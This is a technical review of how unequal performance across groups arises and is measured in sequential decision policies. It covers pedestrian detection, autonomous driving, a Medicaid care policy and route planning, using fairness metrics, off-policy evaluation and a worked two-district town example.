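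Children may be harder to detect because they are small. Li and colleagues show that the detectors tended to miss people who appeared small in the image, and that children usually appeared small. But they didn't compare children with adults who appeared equally small, so a shortage of children in the training data could also have contributed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) considers two other possible causes of unequal detection: a person's pose and whether something partly hides them.

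Recent work hasn't settled the question of skin type. *InsightBoard* (2026) presents a dashboard for spotting group differences during training and tests it on BDD100K. Its pilot data contain 847 people labelled as having dark skin, still far fewer than the 4,000 that Wilson and colleagues wanted.

### From seeing a pedestrian to stopping

Detection is one input to a driving policy, and a missed detection doesn't always change what the car does. These studies tested single images, but a car takes many images as it approaches a pedestrian. A detector that missed a child in 44% of images would miss the child ten times in a row only about 0.03% of the time if the misses were independent. The real rate would be higher, because a child who is small or badly lit in one image is probably still small or badly lit in the next. Cars may also have other sensors, such as LiDAR. The gap in detection could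 therefore be much larger than the gap in safety, but tests on single images can't measure the difference.

Accurate detection doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Yoldas and colleagues described pedestrians to language models in words, so the models didn't have to detect anyone, but some stopped less often for certain people. Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time for pedestrians described as "paralysed" and at least 99.6% of the time for every other description related to disability. Qwen-3 stopped for "paralysed" pedestrians only 10% of the time.

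Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that can interpret images. They used only scenes in which the model had classified the pedestrian as wanting to cross and the car as needing to stop. When they asked whether the car should stop, the typical rate of "yes" answers ranged from 1% to 30% across models. The models recognized the situation but still chose the wrong action, so testing recognition alone would have missed the problem.

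### An audit by race in health care

Groups can also fare differently under policies that don't involve streets. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Care teams decide each week whom to contact and how, for example by phone or with a home visit. The researchers used past records to train a policy that recommends one of nine actions. The policy gets a negative reward when a patient has an adverse event, such as an acute health crisis, and zero otherwise, so a return closer to zero is better.

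They estimated the policy's return for each racial group by combining reweighted records with a model of future rewards.

| Group | Patients' records | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |

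The whole interval for "Other" lies below the intervals for Black and White patients, so there seems to be a return gap, although Basu and colleagues describe the estimates as overlapping across groups, and most do. The policy didn't necessarily make worse decisions for the "Other" group, because those patients may have had more health crises under any policy. The study can't calculate regret because it has no estimate of the best achievable return. The overall estimates were also almost identical for all the main methods in the study, including one that copied past decisions. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of adverse events.

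A shortage of records doesn't explain the pattern well. The "Other" group had the second-largest number of records and the lowest return, while the smallest group, Asian patients, ranked in the middle. Having few records mainly made the estimates less certain, and the intervals for Asian and Hispanic patients are about twice as wide as those for the other groups.

Small groups are also treated differently in training. The method predicts the risk of harm in each situation and learns only from situations below a cut-off, set separately for each group. If a group has fewer than 200 records for setting its cut-off, the method uses the whole population's cut-off instead. This avoids an unstable estimate, but it means the cut-off for the smallest groups is based mostly on other people, as the shared slowness factor was for South.

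### When a map of homes misleads

For a route planner, the calculation at the start of this section should use the share of each group's trips made in South, instead of the share of its members who live there, because people also travel outside their home district. If people from South made half their trips in North, and people from North made a tenth of theirs in South, people from South would lose an average of 1 minute per trip and people from North 0.2. The gap would be 0.8 minutes, but auditors who assumed that everyone stayed in their home district would calculate a gap of 2 minutes.

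*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) defines groups by the combination of areas that people regularly visit. In its example, a bank's model approves loans for 40% of people who regularly spend time near all three of a place of worship, a discount supermarket and a residential block, compared with 60% of everyone else. A map of approval rates by home address could miss this pattern, because the areas can be far apart and people who visit only one of them may not be affected.

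Their method identifies where each person regularly stops, matches the stops to squares on a grid, and searches for combinations of squares whose visitors get unusual results. It repeats this with several grids, because the size and position of the squares can change the answer. The researchers tested it on thousands of synthetic datasets containing planted unfairness. It was effective at detecting the unfairness and identifying the people affected, but how well it located the areas depended on the grid. It hasn't yet shown how common such patterns are in real services. It also compares the decisions people receive, not the accuracy of those decisions, so an auditor of a route planner would have to give it a measure such as each traveller's avoidable delay.

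A map of places can't reveal a failure that affects a group spread evenly across a city. Suppose that 5% of people in both North and South use wheelchairs, and that the planner adds 10 minutes to each of their trips because it has no data on steps or kerbs. The average trip gets half a minute longer in both districts, so the gap between the districts doesn't change. The age gap in pedestrian detection may be largely of this kind, because children live in almost every neighbourhood. Researchers needed labels for individual people to find it.

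### Which links have researchers measured together?

Skewed data lead to harm in four steps. The data cover some places or people poorly, the model makes worse predictions about them, the policy makes worse decisions, and a particular group ends up with longer trips, more injuries or less help. The table shows which of these steps the main studies measured, including two studies from earlier sections.

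| Evidence | Coverage | Predictions | Decisions | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving images by postcode | Counted | No | No | Areas by income |
| Crowd-flow models | Varied on purpose | Yes | No | Areas by social vulnerability |
| NAVSIM geographic split | Varied on purpose | No | Yes | None |
| 2019 detection study | Counted | Yes | No | Skin type |
| Test of eight detectors | No | Yes | No | Age, gender and skin type |
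| Language models at crossings | No | No | Yes | Several, including disability |
| Rescue drone | Complete census | No | Simulated | Age and ethnicity |
| Medicaid policy | Counted | No | Estimated | Race |

The crowd-flow experiment links skewed data to less accurate predictions for vulnerable areas, but it doesn't test decisions based on those predictions. The NAVSIM experiment links leaving streets out of the training data to worse driving plans, but not to the people who use those streets. The Medicaid study reports both group sizes and estimated returns, but it didn't vary how much data each group had, so it can't show that group size affected the returns. None of these studies measured actual delays or injuries by group.

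No known study has trained a routing or driving policy with and without data from poorer postcodes, then compared how well the two versions serve the people who travel there. Judging by the BDD100K counts, New York would be a good place to try this first.

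## Which measures reveal unequal performance in sequential decisions?

An average over all users can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a delivery robot completes 98% of its trips in the North district and 60% in the South district. If 95% of the test trips are in North, the overall success rate is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. But if the robot's customers are split evenly between the districts, their average success rate is 79%.

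The average can also rise while the gap widens. An update that raised North's rate to 99% and cut South's to 45% would lift the test score to 96.3%, because one point in North counts as much as 19 points in South. Reweighting the test to match actual use would correct the average, but the resulting score of 79% would not show the gap, because a robot that succeeds 79% of the time in both districts would get the same score.

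*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical logistics company that trains a policy to maximize completed deliveries. The total rises, but service to some addresses gets much worse. When engineers increase the reward for those addresses, the policy neglects others. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that average regret, like average return, can hide poor results for rare individuals. An audit therefore needs a score for each group and a way to compare the scores.

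### The return gap and the worst-group return

Let J_g be the expected return of group g, averaged over the situations in which that group's trips begin. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, define the return gap between groups A and B as

return gap = |J_A − J_B|.

Two groups have "return parity" if the gap between their returns is no larger than a chosen limit, ε. With more than two groups, an auditor can measure the gap by subtracting the lowest return from the highest. The worst-group return is the lowest J_g.

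Three possible planners for the invented town show how these measures differ. The average assumes that 95% of trips are in North.

| Planner | Return in North | Return in South | Average | Return gap | Worst-group return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared slowness factor | −4 | −8 | −4.2 | 4 | −8 |
| Main road for everybody | −6 | −6 | −6.0 | 0 | −6 |
| Correct factor for each district | −4 | −6 | −4.1 | 2 | −6 |

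The second planner has no return gap only because it makes people in North 2 minutes slower than they need to be, and it does no more for South than the third planner does. The worst-group return is the same for both planners because it covers only the worst-off group. Publishing each group's return alongside these measures avoids both problems.

A return gap can also come from the environment rather than the policy. Chi and colleagues give an example in which two groups start in different states and no action leads from one state to the other. One state gives a reward and the other gives none, so the gap is the same under every policy.

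Developers can also set a minimum return for every group. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) tests this in a simulation where the policy with the highest total reward stays with one group forever, earning up to 0.3 per step. The paper's algorithm soon gave every group at least the required minimum of 0.04 per step. Raising the minimum made the groups' returns more equal but reduced the total reward.

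### Severe failures

Average returns can be equal even if a policy fails badly far more often for one group. Suppose every trip in North takes 10 minutes. In South, 95% of trips take 8 minutes and 5% take 48 minutes because the planner sends people down a blocked road. The average is 10 minutes in both districts, so the return gap is zero.

The severe failure rate is the share of a group's episodes with a return below some threshold c:

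F_g = P(return < c | group g).

With a threshold of −30, the rate is 0% in North and 5% in South. In the NAVSIM tests, this kind of measure showed that most of the loss on unfamiliar streets came from plans that scored zero.

Failure rates are only useful if they are measured in new situations. When Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on their geographic split, 1.4% of its plans scored zero on its training scenes, compared with 10.6% on new ones.

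Estimating failure rates also takes a lot of data. If a policy has no failures in n independent trips, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred trips in South without a failure would thus be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. The threshold for failure also matters, since a plan that leaves the road by a few centimetres gets the same zero on NAVSIM as one that causes a crash.

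### Welfare functions

A welfare function combines the groups' returns into one score. Some welfare functions give more weight to groups that are worse off. The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ u_n, and calculates

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_nu_n,

where the weights are positive and get smaller as the returns get larger. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it comes from economics, where its original purpose was to measure income inequality.

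*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the function because it meets three requirements. A fair policy should help one user whenever it can do so without hurting the others. It should treat identical users alike. Moving some benefit from a better-off user to a worse-off one should count as an improvement, a requirement economists call the Pigou-Dalton principle.

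With a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off district and 1/3 on the other, the shared factor scores −6.7, the main road for everybody −6.0 and the correct factors −5.3, the highest of the three. With equal weights, the shared factor and the main road would tie at −6, and any extra weight on the worse-off district puts the main road ahead. Putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the worst-group return, as *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* points out.

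The weights are a value judgement and can't be derived from data. The function also gives each group one entry regardless of its size. An auditor comparing a district of 500 people with one of 50,000 should decide whether that is appropriate.

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns:

W = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u_n)^(1/n).

Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users 10 and 0 with one that gives them 4 each. The first has the higher total, but its Nash welfare is 0, compared with 4 for the second. Another advantage of Nash welfare is that the same policy scores highest even if one group's returns are measured in different units.

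However, Nash welfare doesn't work with negative returns such as minutes lost. An auditor could instead count the minutes each planner saves compared with walking. If the walk takes 10 minutes, the three planners score 3.5, 4.0 and 4.9. If it takes 8 minutes, the shared factor saves people in South no time and its score drops to 0, so the scores depend heavily on the baseline.

Researchers disagree about whether to average returns across episodes before or after applying a welfare function. Fan and colleagues give the example of a policy that flips a coin in each episode and gives everything to one of two users. Each user gets half on average, so the welfare of the average returns is 0.5. But one user gets nothing in every episode, so the average welfare per episode is 0. Fan and colleagues prefer to average the welfare of each episode because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is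 unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to average the returns first and argue that maximizing average welfare can't guarantee fair treatment.

Which version of Nash welfare to use probably depends on whether good service on one day makes up for bad service on another. It might for a commuter whose route is sometimes slow, but not for someone waiting for an ambulance. Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest average Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, but measuring it for an existing policy is easy. An auditor can therefore calculate both versions from the same records. A big difference between them would show that the groups are badly served at different times.

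### Equal rates of service

Some policies make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer a loan or accept a ride request. The two best-known fairness measures for such decisions are demographic parity and equal opportunity. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, extend them to sequences of decisions. They separate the decision-maker's reward, such as a bank's profit, from the benefit to the individual, ρ. For a loan, ρ is 1 if the bank offers it and 0 if not. Demographic parity requires

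E_A[ρ] = E_B[ρ],

where each average covers all the states and actions that the group meets under the policy. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison but only among qualified people.

Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, calculate both from a history of decisions:

demographic parity compares (accepted people) / (all people),

equal opportunity compares (qualified people accepted) / (all qualified people).

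The terms vary between papers. For example, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) uses "demographic parity" to mean similar returns across groups, which Chi and colleagues call "return parity".

For a driverless taxi service, demographic parity would compare the share of ride requests accepted in each district. It is easy to calculate but does not measure ride quality or whether the service accepted the right requests. Cimpean and colleagues give the example of an employer that meets demographic parity by hiring underqualified women, then cites their poor results as a reason to hire more men.

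Equal opportunity would compare only the requests that a car could have completed safely. This is closer to what most people mean by fair treatment, but the service never learns whether a refused trip would have gone well, just as a bank never learns whether the loans it turns down would have been repaid. Cimpean and colleagues note that in fraud detection, a bank can fill part of the gap by checking random transactions that it didn't flag. For a taxi service, the measure is hardest to calculate in the districts where it refuses the most trips, because it has the least evidence there.

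### Equal at every step, unequal overall

Rates can match at every step of a sequence even though one group gets much less service overall. In one example, a service receives 200 requests from each district over two steps.

| District | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 of 100 served (90%) | 10 of 100 served (10%) | 100 of 200 served (50%) |
| South | 9 of 10 served (90%) | 19 of 190 served (10%) | 28 of 200 served (14%) |

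The overall rates differ because most of South's requests come in step 2, when the service is bad for everybody. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The difference may or may not be unfair. If a storm caused the bad service in step 2, the operator may have had no choice. But if the operator schedules its vehicles around the hours when people in North travel, the step-by-step rates don't show the effect of that decision.

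*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) penalizes differences between groups' acceptance rates at each step, so its method would have nothing to correct here.

Adding up the gaps from each step can fail in the same way. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, give an extreme example of a bank that rejects its only blue applicant and all 100 red applicants in the first step. In the second, it approves all 100 blue applicants and the only red one. The two groups have equal approval rates at each step, so the gaps add up to zero, although across both steps the bank has approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones.

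Suppose the bank had instead approved one red applicant in the first step and none in the second. Red applicants would still have received one loan, but the gaps would no longer add up to zero. A bank trying to minimize the sum would therefore prefer to make red applicants wait for the second step. Xu and colleagues call this "temporal discrimination". It happens because one person's approval counts 100 times as much in a step with one applicant as in a step with 100.

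Xu and colleagues apply this criticism to the measures from Chi and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, and *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes those measures similarly. The criticism applies if the reward at each step is a group's acceptance rate, but not to a route planner if the auditor calculates each trip's return and then averages over trips, because every trip then counts once.

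Checks on single decisions can also miss the effects of earlier decisions. Wen and colleagues used credit-score data to simulate a bank, with White applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority. The bank started with less information about the minority, and being refused a loan made applicants less able to repay a later one. The researchers set a limit of 0.10 on the gap in loan offers between the two groups.

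| Bank's policy | Gap in loan offers | Bank's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, with no limit on the gap | 0.42 | 10.43 |
| Limits the gap but ignores the effects of its decisions | 0.14 | 10.41 |
| Limits the gap and accounts for those effects | 0.10 | 10.40 |
| Treats all applicants alike, whatever their credit record | 0 | 10.00 |

The second policy broke the limit because it didn't account for how its decisions would change who applied later. Wen and colleagues chose several settings by hand, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about real banks.

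### Equal Long-term Benefit Rate

Xu and colleagues propose a measure that adds up the numbers before dividing. For each group, they define the "supply" as what the group receives, such as served requests, and the "demand" as what it asks for or needs. The Long-term Benefit Rate is

R_g = (total expected supply to g) / (total expected demand from g),

and the bias of a policy is the highest R_g minus the lowest. In the two-step example, the rates are 50% and 14%, so the bias is 36 percentage points. The totals can include a discount factor that makes later steps count for less.

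Changing the definitions of supply and demand gives long-term versions of other measures. The result is demographic parity if demand is the number of applicants and supply is the number accepted, and equal opportunity if both count only qualified applicants.

Xu and colleagues also developed a training method that maximizes reward minus a penalty for the square of the bias. In simulations, they compared it with a method that ignored fairness, one that subtracted past bias from the reward, and one that tried to reduce bias only at the next step.

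| Simulation | Supply / demand | Result of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| A bank lends to two groups | Loans to people who would repay / all applicants who would repay | Bias of 0.02, which was 87.5% lower than when ignoring fairness |
| A health agency vaccinates people in a social network | Vaccinations / new infections | Bias of 0.01, with the same reward as when ignoring fairness |
| An agency divides 30 units of attention between five sites | Incidents discovered / all incidents | Lowest bias and highest reward of the four methods |

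In the vaccination test, subtracting past bias from the reward reduced bias as much as the new method did, but gave a much lower reward. The new method's low bias is not surprising, since it was the only method trained directly on the measure used to score it. Its high rewards are the more useful finding. All three tests were simulations, so they don't show how well the method would work in a real service.

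The measure's main weakness is that it includes only the ratio, not the level of demand. Two groups could have the same ratio of vaccinations to infections while both have far too many infections. Demand can also fall for bad reasons. If people in South give up on a service that rarely accepts them, their requests drop and their benefit rate may rise. Xu and colleagues suggest adding separate terms for demand to the training objective. An auditor should at least publish the totals as well as the ratio.

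### What makes an audit valid?

Even a good measure can mislead if the test is badly designed. The first requirement is to test a driving policy in places it was not trained on, because familiar streets can make it look better than it is, as NAVSIM showed. The validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, must also come from places outside the training data. In NAVSIM's original split, 83.8% of validation scenes were within 4 metres of a training scene, so choosing the version with the best validation score could favour the one that had memorized the most.

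An auditor should also score both policies on the same test set, because in the NAVSIM study, scoring each model on its own split's test set hid much of the loss. North and South don't share streets, but the auditor can compare the two policies on the same streets within each district and then see whether South gains or loses more than North.

The next problem is how to calculate the uncertainty. Scenes from one drive share the same weather, traffic and road, so they provide less information than the same number of independent scenes. If each of 20 drives supplies 50 scenes and the scores within a drive have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 scenes are worth only about

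1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 64

independent ones. Poh and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole drives. They drew drives at random, allowing repeats, recalculated the result, and did this 2,000 times to get a 95% interval. When they compared two models, they used the same resampled drives for both.

Resampling doesn't make a very small sample reliable. In Las Vegas, DrivoR seemed to lose 10.4 points more on streets that the original training drives had covered than on streets they had missed. The interval, 1.5 to 20.4, excluded zero, but only 41 scenes were on missed streets, and Poh and colleagues rightly treated the result as uninformative. Resampling test drives also doesn't account for randomness in training. LTF's overall loss ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points depending on which pair of training runs they compared, so an audit of a training method should include several runs.

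Separate drives may not be independent either, because neighbouring places tend to be alike. Flynn and colleagues note that common bias measures assume independent data, and cite research showing that ignoring spatial clustering produces too many false alarms. One bad junction could slow trips in five adjoining districts, and an auditor who counted the delays as five separate findings would be overconfident. Resampling whole neighbourhoods is a simple way to reduce this problem if there are enough of them.

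The results can also depend on where the auditor draws the boundaries. If the town's auditor compared East with West, and each contained half of North's trips and half of South's, the robot's success rate would be 79% in both and the gap would disappear. Similarly, the gap in the audit of mobility predictions by race shrank when the researchers used counties instead of smaller areas.

Poh and colleagues checked their boundaries in two ways. They measured the loss at different distances from the nearest training drive. It was largest within 2 metres and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres, which supports their 5-metre cut-off for a covered street. They also left out all of Pittsburgh, so they needed no boundaries inside the city, and again found a large loss.

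Testing many groups creates false alarms too. If an auditor runs independent tests at the 5% level on 20 groups that have no real disadvantage, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns that a large effect in a subgroup may come from noise or a small sample.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of equality. Suppose North's return is −4.0, give or take 0.1, and South's is −4.3, give or take 0.8. The estimated gap is 0.3 minutes, which would pass a limit of 0.5, but the true returns could be −3.9 and −5.1, a gap of 1.2. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against this during training by accepting a policy only if the gap between an optimistic estimate for one group and a pessimistic estimate for the other is within the limit. Having little data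 on a group therefore makes a policy harder to approve, which gives the developer a reason to collect more.

### Estimating a new policy's return from old logs

Operators often want to know how a policy will treat each group before anyone uses it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of a new policy from decisions made under an old one. The basic method, importance sampling, is the reweighting that an analyst could use to value South's side street. For n logged trips with returns G₁, …, G_n, the estimate is

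V̂ = (w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n) / n.

The weight w of a trip is the probability that the new policy would make all the trip's decisions, divided by the probability that the old drivers would. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this weight corrects for the difference between the two policies. To compare groups, the analyst calculates a separate estimate from each group's trips. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) defines a policy's value for each subgroup in this way.

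The estimate is right on average if the log covers everything the new policy would do, but it can be far off in any one log. For the policy that always takes the side street, the error is much larger in South, where each usable trip has a weight of 25.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Logged trips | 9,500 | 500 |
| Usable trips expected | 380 | 20 |
| Typical error from chance variation in the number of usable trips | 0.2 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
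| Usable trips expected if the route needs two such choices | 15 | 0.8 |
| Chance of no usable trips on that longer route | Almost zero | 45% |

If 25 drivers in South happened to take the side street instead of 20, the estimated return would be −10, even if each of those trips took exactly 8 minutes. With no usable trips, every weight is zero and so is the estimate, which would look better than any real trip because returns in this town are negative.

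Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. This removes the error in the table's third row, but the estimate is undefined when there are no usable trips. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes that the weighted version is slightly biased but varies less. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens, 2022) reduces the variance by leaving some states out of the weights, which makes sense for junctions where the choice hardly affects the trip.

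The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a useful check, and *Statistically Efficient Variance Reduction with Double Policy Estimation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes it as a measure of this variance. In the example, it is 380 in North and 20 in South. An auditor should publish it for each group, because a count of 500 trips makes the evidence from South seem much stronger than it is.

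Doubly robust methods combine reweighting with a model's predictions of future rewards, so they can often give steadier estimates. But if South has few usable trips, the model may extrapolate from North's streets to predict South's rewards.

Confidence intervals should reveal how little the analyst knows, though they don't always. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a strict interval of

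± b √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where b is the range of possible values and δ is the accepted chance of error. If no trip takes more than 10 minutes, a weight of 25 makes b equal to 250. The 95% interval for the side street is then ±3.5 minutes in North and ±15 minutes in South, which is useless for an 8-minute trip. In practice, analysts use narrower intervals based on a bell curve.

Evaluators can also resample the log to estimate a confidence interval. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) shows that these intervals are guaranteed to be correct only with enough data and coverage, and that real problems often don't meet these conditions. Resampling only reuses recorded trips, so a group with poor coverage may get an interval that is much too narrow. If South's log has few usable trips, a small, careful trial there would give better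 evidence than a more sophisticated calculation.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the auditor wants to know, and most audits will need several.

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the policy serve its users as a whole? | Average return, weighted by actual use | Any gap between groups |
| How different are the groups' results? | Return gap | Whether every group does badly, and why the results differ |
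| How does the worst-served group fare? | Worst-group return | Gains and losses for everyone else |
| Which group has the most disasters? | Severe failure rate by group | Small losses that happen often |
| Which policy is better if worse-off groups count for more? | Generalised Gini or Nash welfare | Which group does badly |
| Do groups get favourable decisions equally often? | Demographic parity | The quality of the service and differences in need |
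| Do qualified people in each group have the same chance? | Equal opportunity | Qualified people whom the policy turned away and nobody checked |
| Does each group get the same share of what it asks for over time? | Equal Long-term Benefit Rate | People who have stopped asking |
| How might a new policy treat each group? | Off-policy estimate for each group, with its interval and effective sample size | The results of actions missing from that group's log |

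## How much of a gap comes from the data, and when is it unfair?

In the invented town, a planner with one slowness factor for everybody gives people in North a 4-minute trip and people in South an 8-minute one, a gap of 4 minutes. The best possible times are 4 minutes in North and 6 in South, so a perfect planner would still leave a gap of 2 minutes. The other 2 minutes are regret, the time that people in South lose because the planner picks the wrong road.

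The same split works for any two districts:

return gap = gap between the best possible returns + difference in regret.

| Planner | South's extra minutes | Part due to the place | Part due to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared slowness factor | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Main road for everybody | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Correct factor for each district | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, all the regret is in North, so it counts as −2.

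Regret in minutes is the same for a 2-minute loss on a 6-minute trip as on an hour's drive. Dividing the policy's result by the best local policy's result corrects for this. In South, the shared factor makes trips 8/6 = 1.33 times as long as necessary, while in North the ratio is 1. The ratio is less useful for policies whose returns can be positive or negative, and it becomes unstable if the best return is close to zero.

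Regret can come from the model as well as the data. Engineers can remove South's regret without any new trips by giving South its own factor. They can also remove it by collecting enough South trips to change the recommendation based on the shared factor, though this leaves people in North worse off. The sparse data and the rigid model cause the regret together, so neither accounts for a fixed share of it.

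An auditor can still measure how much a district's data matter to a given model by training the model with and without them and testing both versions on the same streets. The NAVSIM geographic split worked this way. The method requires data from the neglected district but no estimate of the best policy.

### When nobody knows the best policy

The town is unusual because its true times are known. In practice, auditors have to compare a policy with a stand-in for the best one.

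In *Dynamically Local-Enhancement Planner for Large-Scale Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used another trained policy as the stand-in. They simulated a car meeting merging traffic in two regions, one of which had merging vehicles that were more likely to change lanes in front of the car. They ran each policy 100 times in each region and divided its reward by their strongest policy's reward.

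| Where the policy trained | Where it drove | Ratio to the strongest policy | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | Region 2 | 0.41 | 72% |
| Region 2 | Region 1 | 0.81 | 0% |
| Both, with no information about location | Both | 0.91 | 6% |
| Both, with a separate part for each region (the strongest policy) | Both | 1.00 | 0% |

The strongest policy never crashed in either region, so it was possible to drive in Region 2 without crashing. The 72% collision rate therefore came from what the policy from Region 1 had failed to learn. The policy in the third row had data from both regions but couldn't tell them apart, much like the planner with one slowness factor.

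A stand-in for the best policy can never beat it, so using one can only make regret look smaller than it is. The choice of stand-in can also greatly change the measured regret. In the Singapore driving tests, the policy trained in Boston had a success rate 13 percentage points below that of a locally trained policy and 46 points below that of recorded human driving. A local policy is an especially weak stand-in where local data are scarce, so regret may look smallest in the districts with the worst coverage.

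Human drivers can also be a misleading standard. In the town, 96% of drivers take the main road, so their average time is 5.92 minutes in North and 6.08 in South. An auditor who compared the planner with these drivers would attribute only 0.16 minutes of the 4-minute gap to the place and 3.84 to the planner, when each actually accounts for 2 minutes. The error arises because most drivers in North miss a good shortcut, so the planner's success there looks like favouritism.

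### When equal returns are impossible

Even perfect planning can leave a gap, and Chi and colleagues prove that the gap can be as large as one likes. In their two-state example, where each group is stuck in the state it starts in, the better state pays c(1 − γ) at every step, where γ is the discount factor. The return of the group that starts there is

c(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c,

and the other group's is 0. If γ is 0.9 and the better state pays 1 per step, the gap is 10. Regret is zero for both groups, so the whole gap belongs to the place.

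Chi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap:

return gap ≤ (D_reward + R × D_policy + D_visits) / (1 − γ).

D_reward is the largest difference between the two groups' rewards for the same action in the same state. R is the largest possible size of a reward. D_policy measures how differently the policy acts towards the two groups in the same state, averaged over the states that one of them visits. D_visits is the distance between the two groups' state visitation distributions, counting only differences that could change the average of some function in a chosen set, which includes the groups' rewards.

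The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count towards the return. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so with γ at 0.99 a difference of 0.1 per step can add up to 10 over a long run. The paper leaves this factor out of a simplified version for groups with the same rewards and policy, but its example shows that the factor is necessary. In that example, γ is 0.9, and the two states differ by 1 per step but by 10 in their returns.

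The limit shows where a gap can come from, but it doesn't separate the planner's mistakes from the difficulty of the place. Under the shared factor, people in North and South get the same advice and lose the same reward per minute, so the whole gap comes from D_visits, because people in South spend more minutes on the road. The formula doesn't show that half of those extra minutes were avoidable. Giving each district its own factor raises D_policy above zero and halves the gap, so a policy that treats two groups differently may be the fairer one. Chi and colleagues use the limit to design a training method that makes the groups' visits more alike.

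### Separating the past, the environment and the decisions

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, look for three sources of a gap. Groups may start from different states because of past inequality. The environment may respond differently to them even when they are in the same state and get the same decision. The policy may also make different decisions about them. Deng and colleagues say an environment has "dynamics fairness" if group membership has no direct effect on the reward or the next state.

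To estimate the direct effect on reward, an analyst compares the two groups in the same state and after the same action, then averages over the states and actions of one of them. With North as the starting point, this is

direct effect = Σ P(s, a | North) × [E(R | South, s, a) − E(R | North, s, a)],

where the sum covers every state s and action a. The rest of the gap passes through differences in states and decisions. If each trip in the town counts as one decision from the same starting state, the results are as follows.

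| Planner | Direct effect of being in South | Effect of different decisions | South's return minus North's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared slowness factor | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Correct factor for each district | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Main road for everybody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this method, the streets account for all 4 minutes in the first row, while under regret the planner accounts for 2 of them. These results don't conflict, because the direct effect measures whether the same decision would have had the same result in both districts, and regret measures whether a better decision was available. Both results support giving South its own factor, which fits Deng and colleagues' argument that equal long-term results require different treatment when the environment is unfair.

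In the last row, the direct effect is zero even though South's side street is as slow as ever, because nobody takes it. So while a nonzero direct effect is evidence of an unfair environment, the effect can also be zero in an unfair environment if the policy avoids the places where the unfairness would appear.

The answer also depends on what the analyst includes in the state. If the side street in South is slow because of a school, and the state records whether a street has one, the 4 minutes count toward the difference in states instead of the direct effect. The estimate assumes that no hidden factor influences both the decision and the result. The formula allows nonlinear effects, but it needs records of both groups in the same states and after the same actions. South's log has only 20 such records for the side street, which makes both the diagnosis and the planner less reliable.

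Deng and colleagues tested the method in simulations where they knew the right answer. An agent divided resources between two groups that suffered incidents such as rat infestations. In a grid of 64 experiments, the researchers varied how strongly the rewards or the later states favoured one group. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when the environment was fair and grew as it became more unfair.

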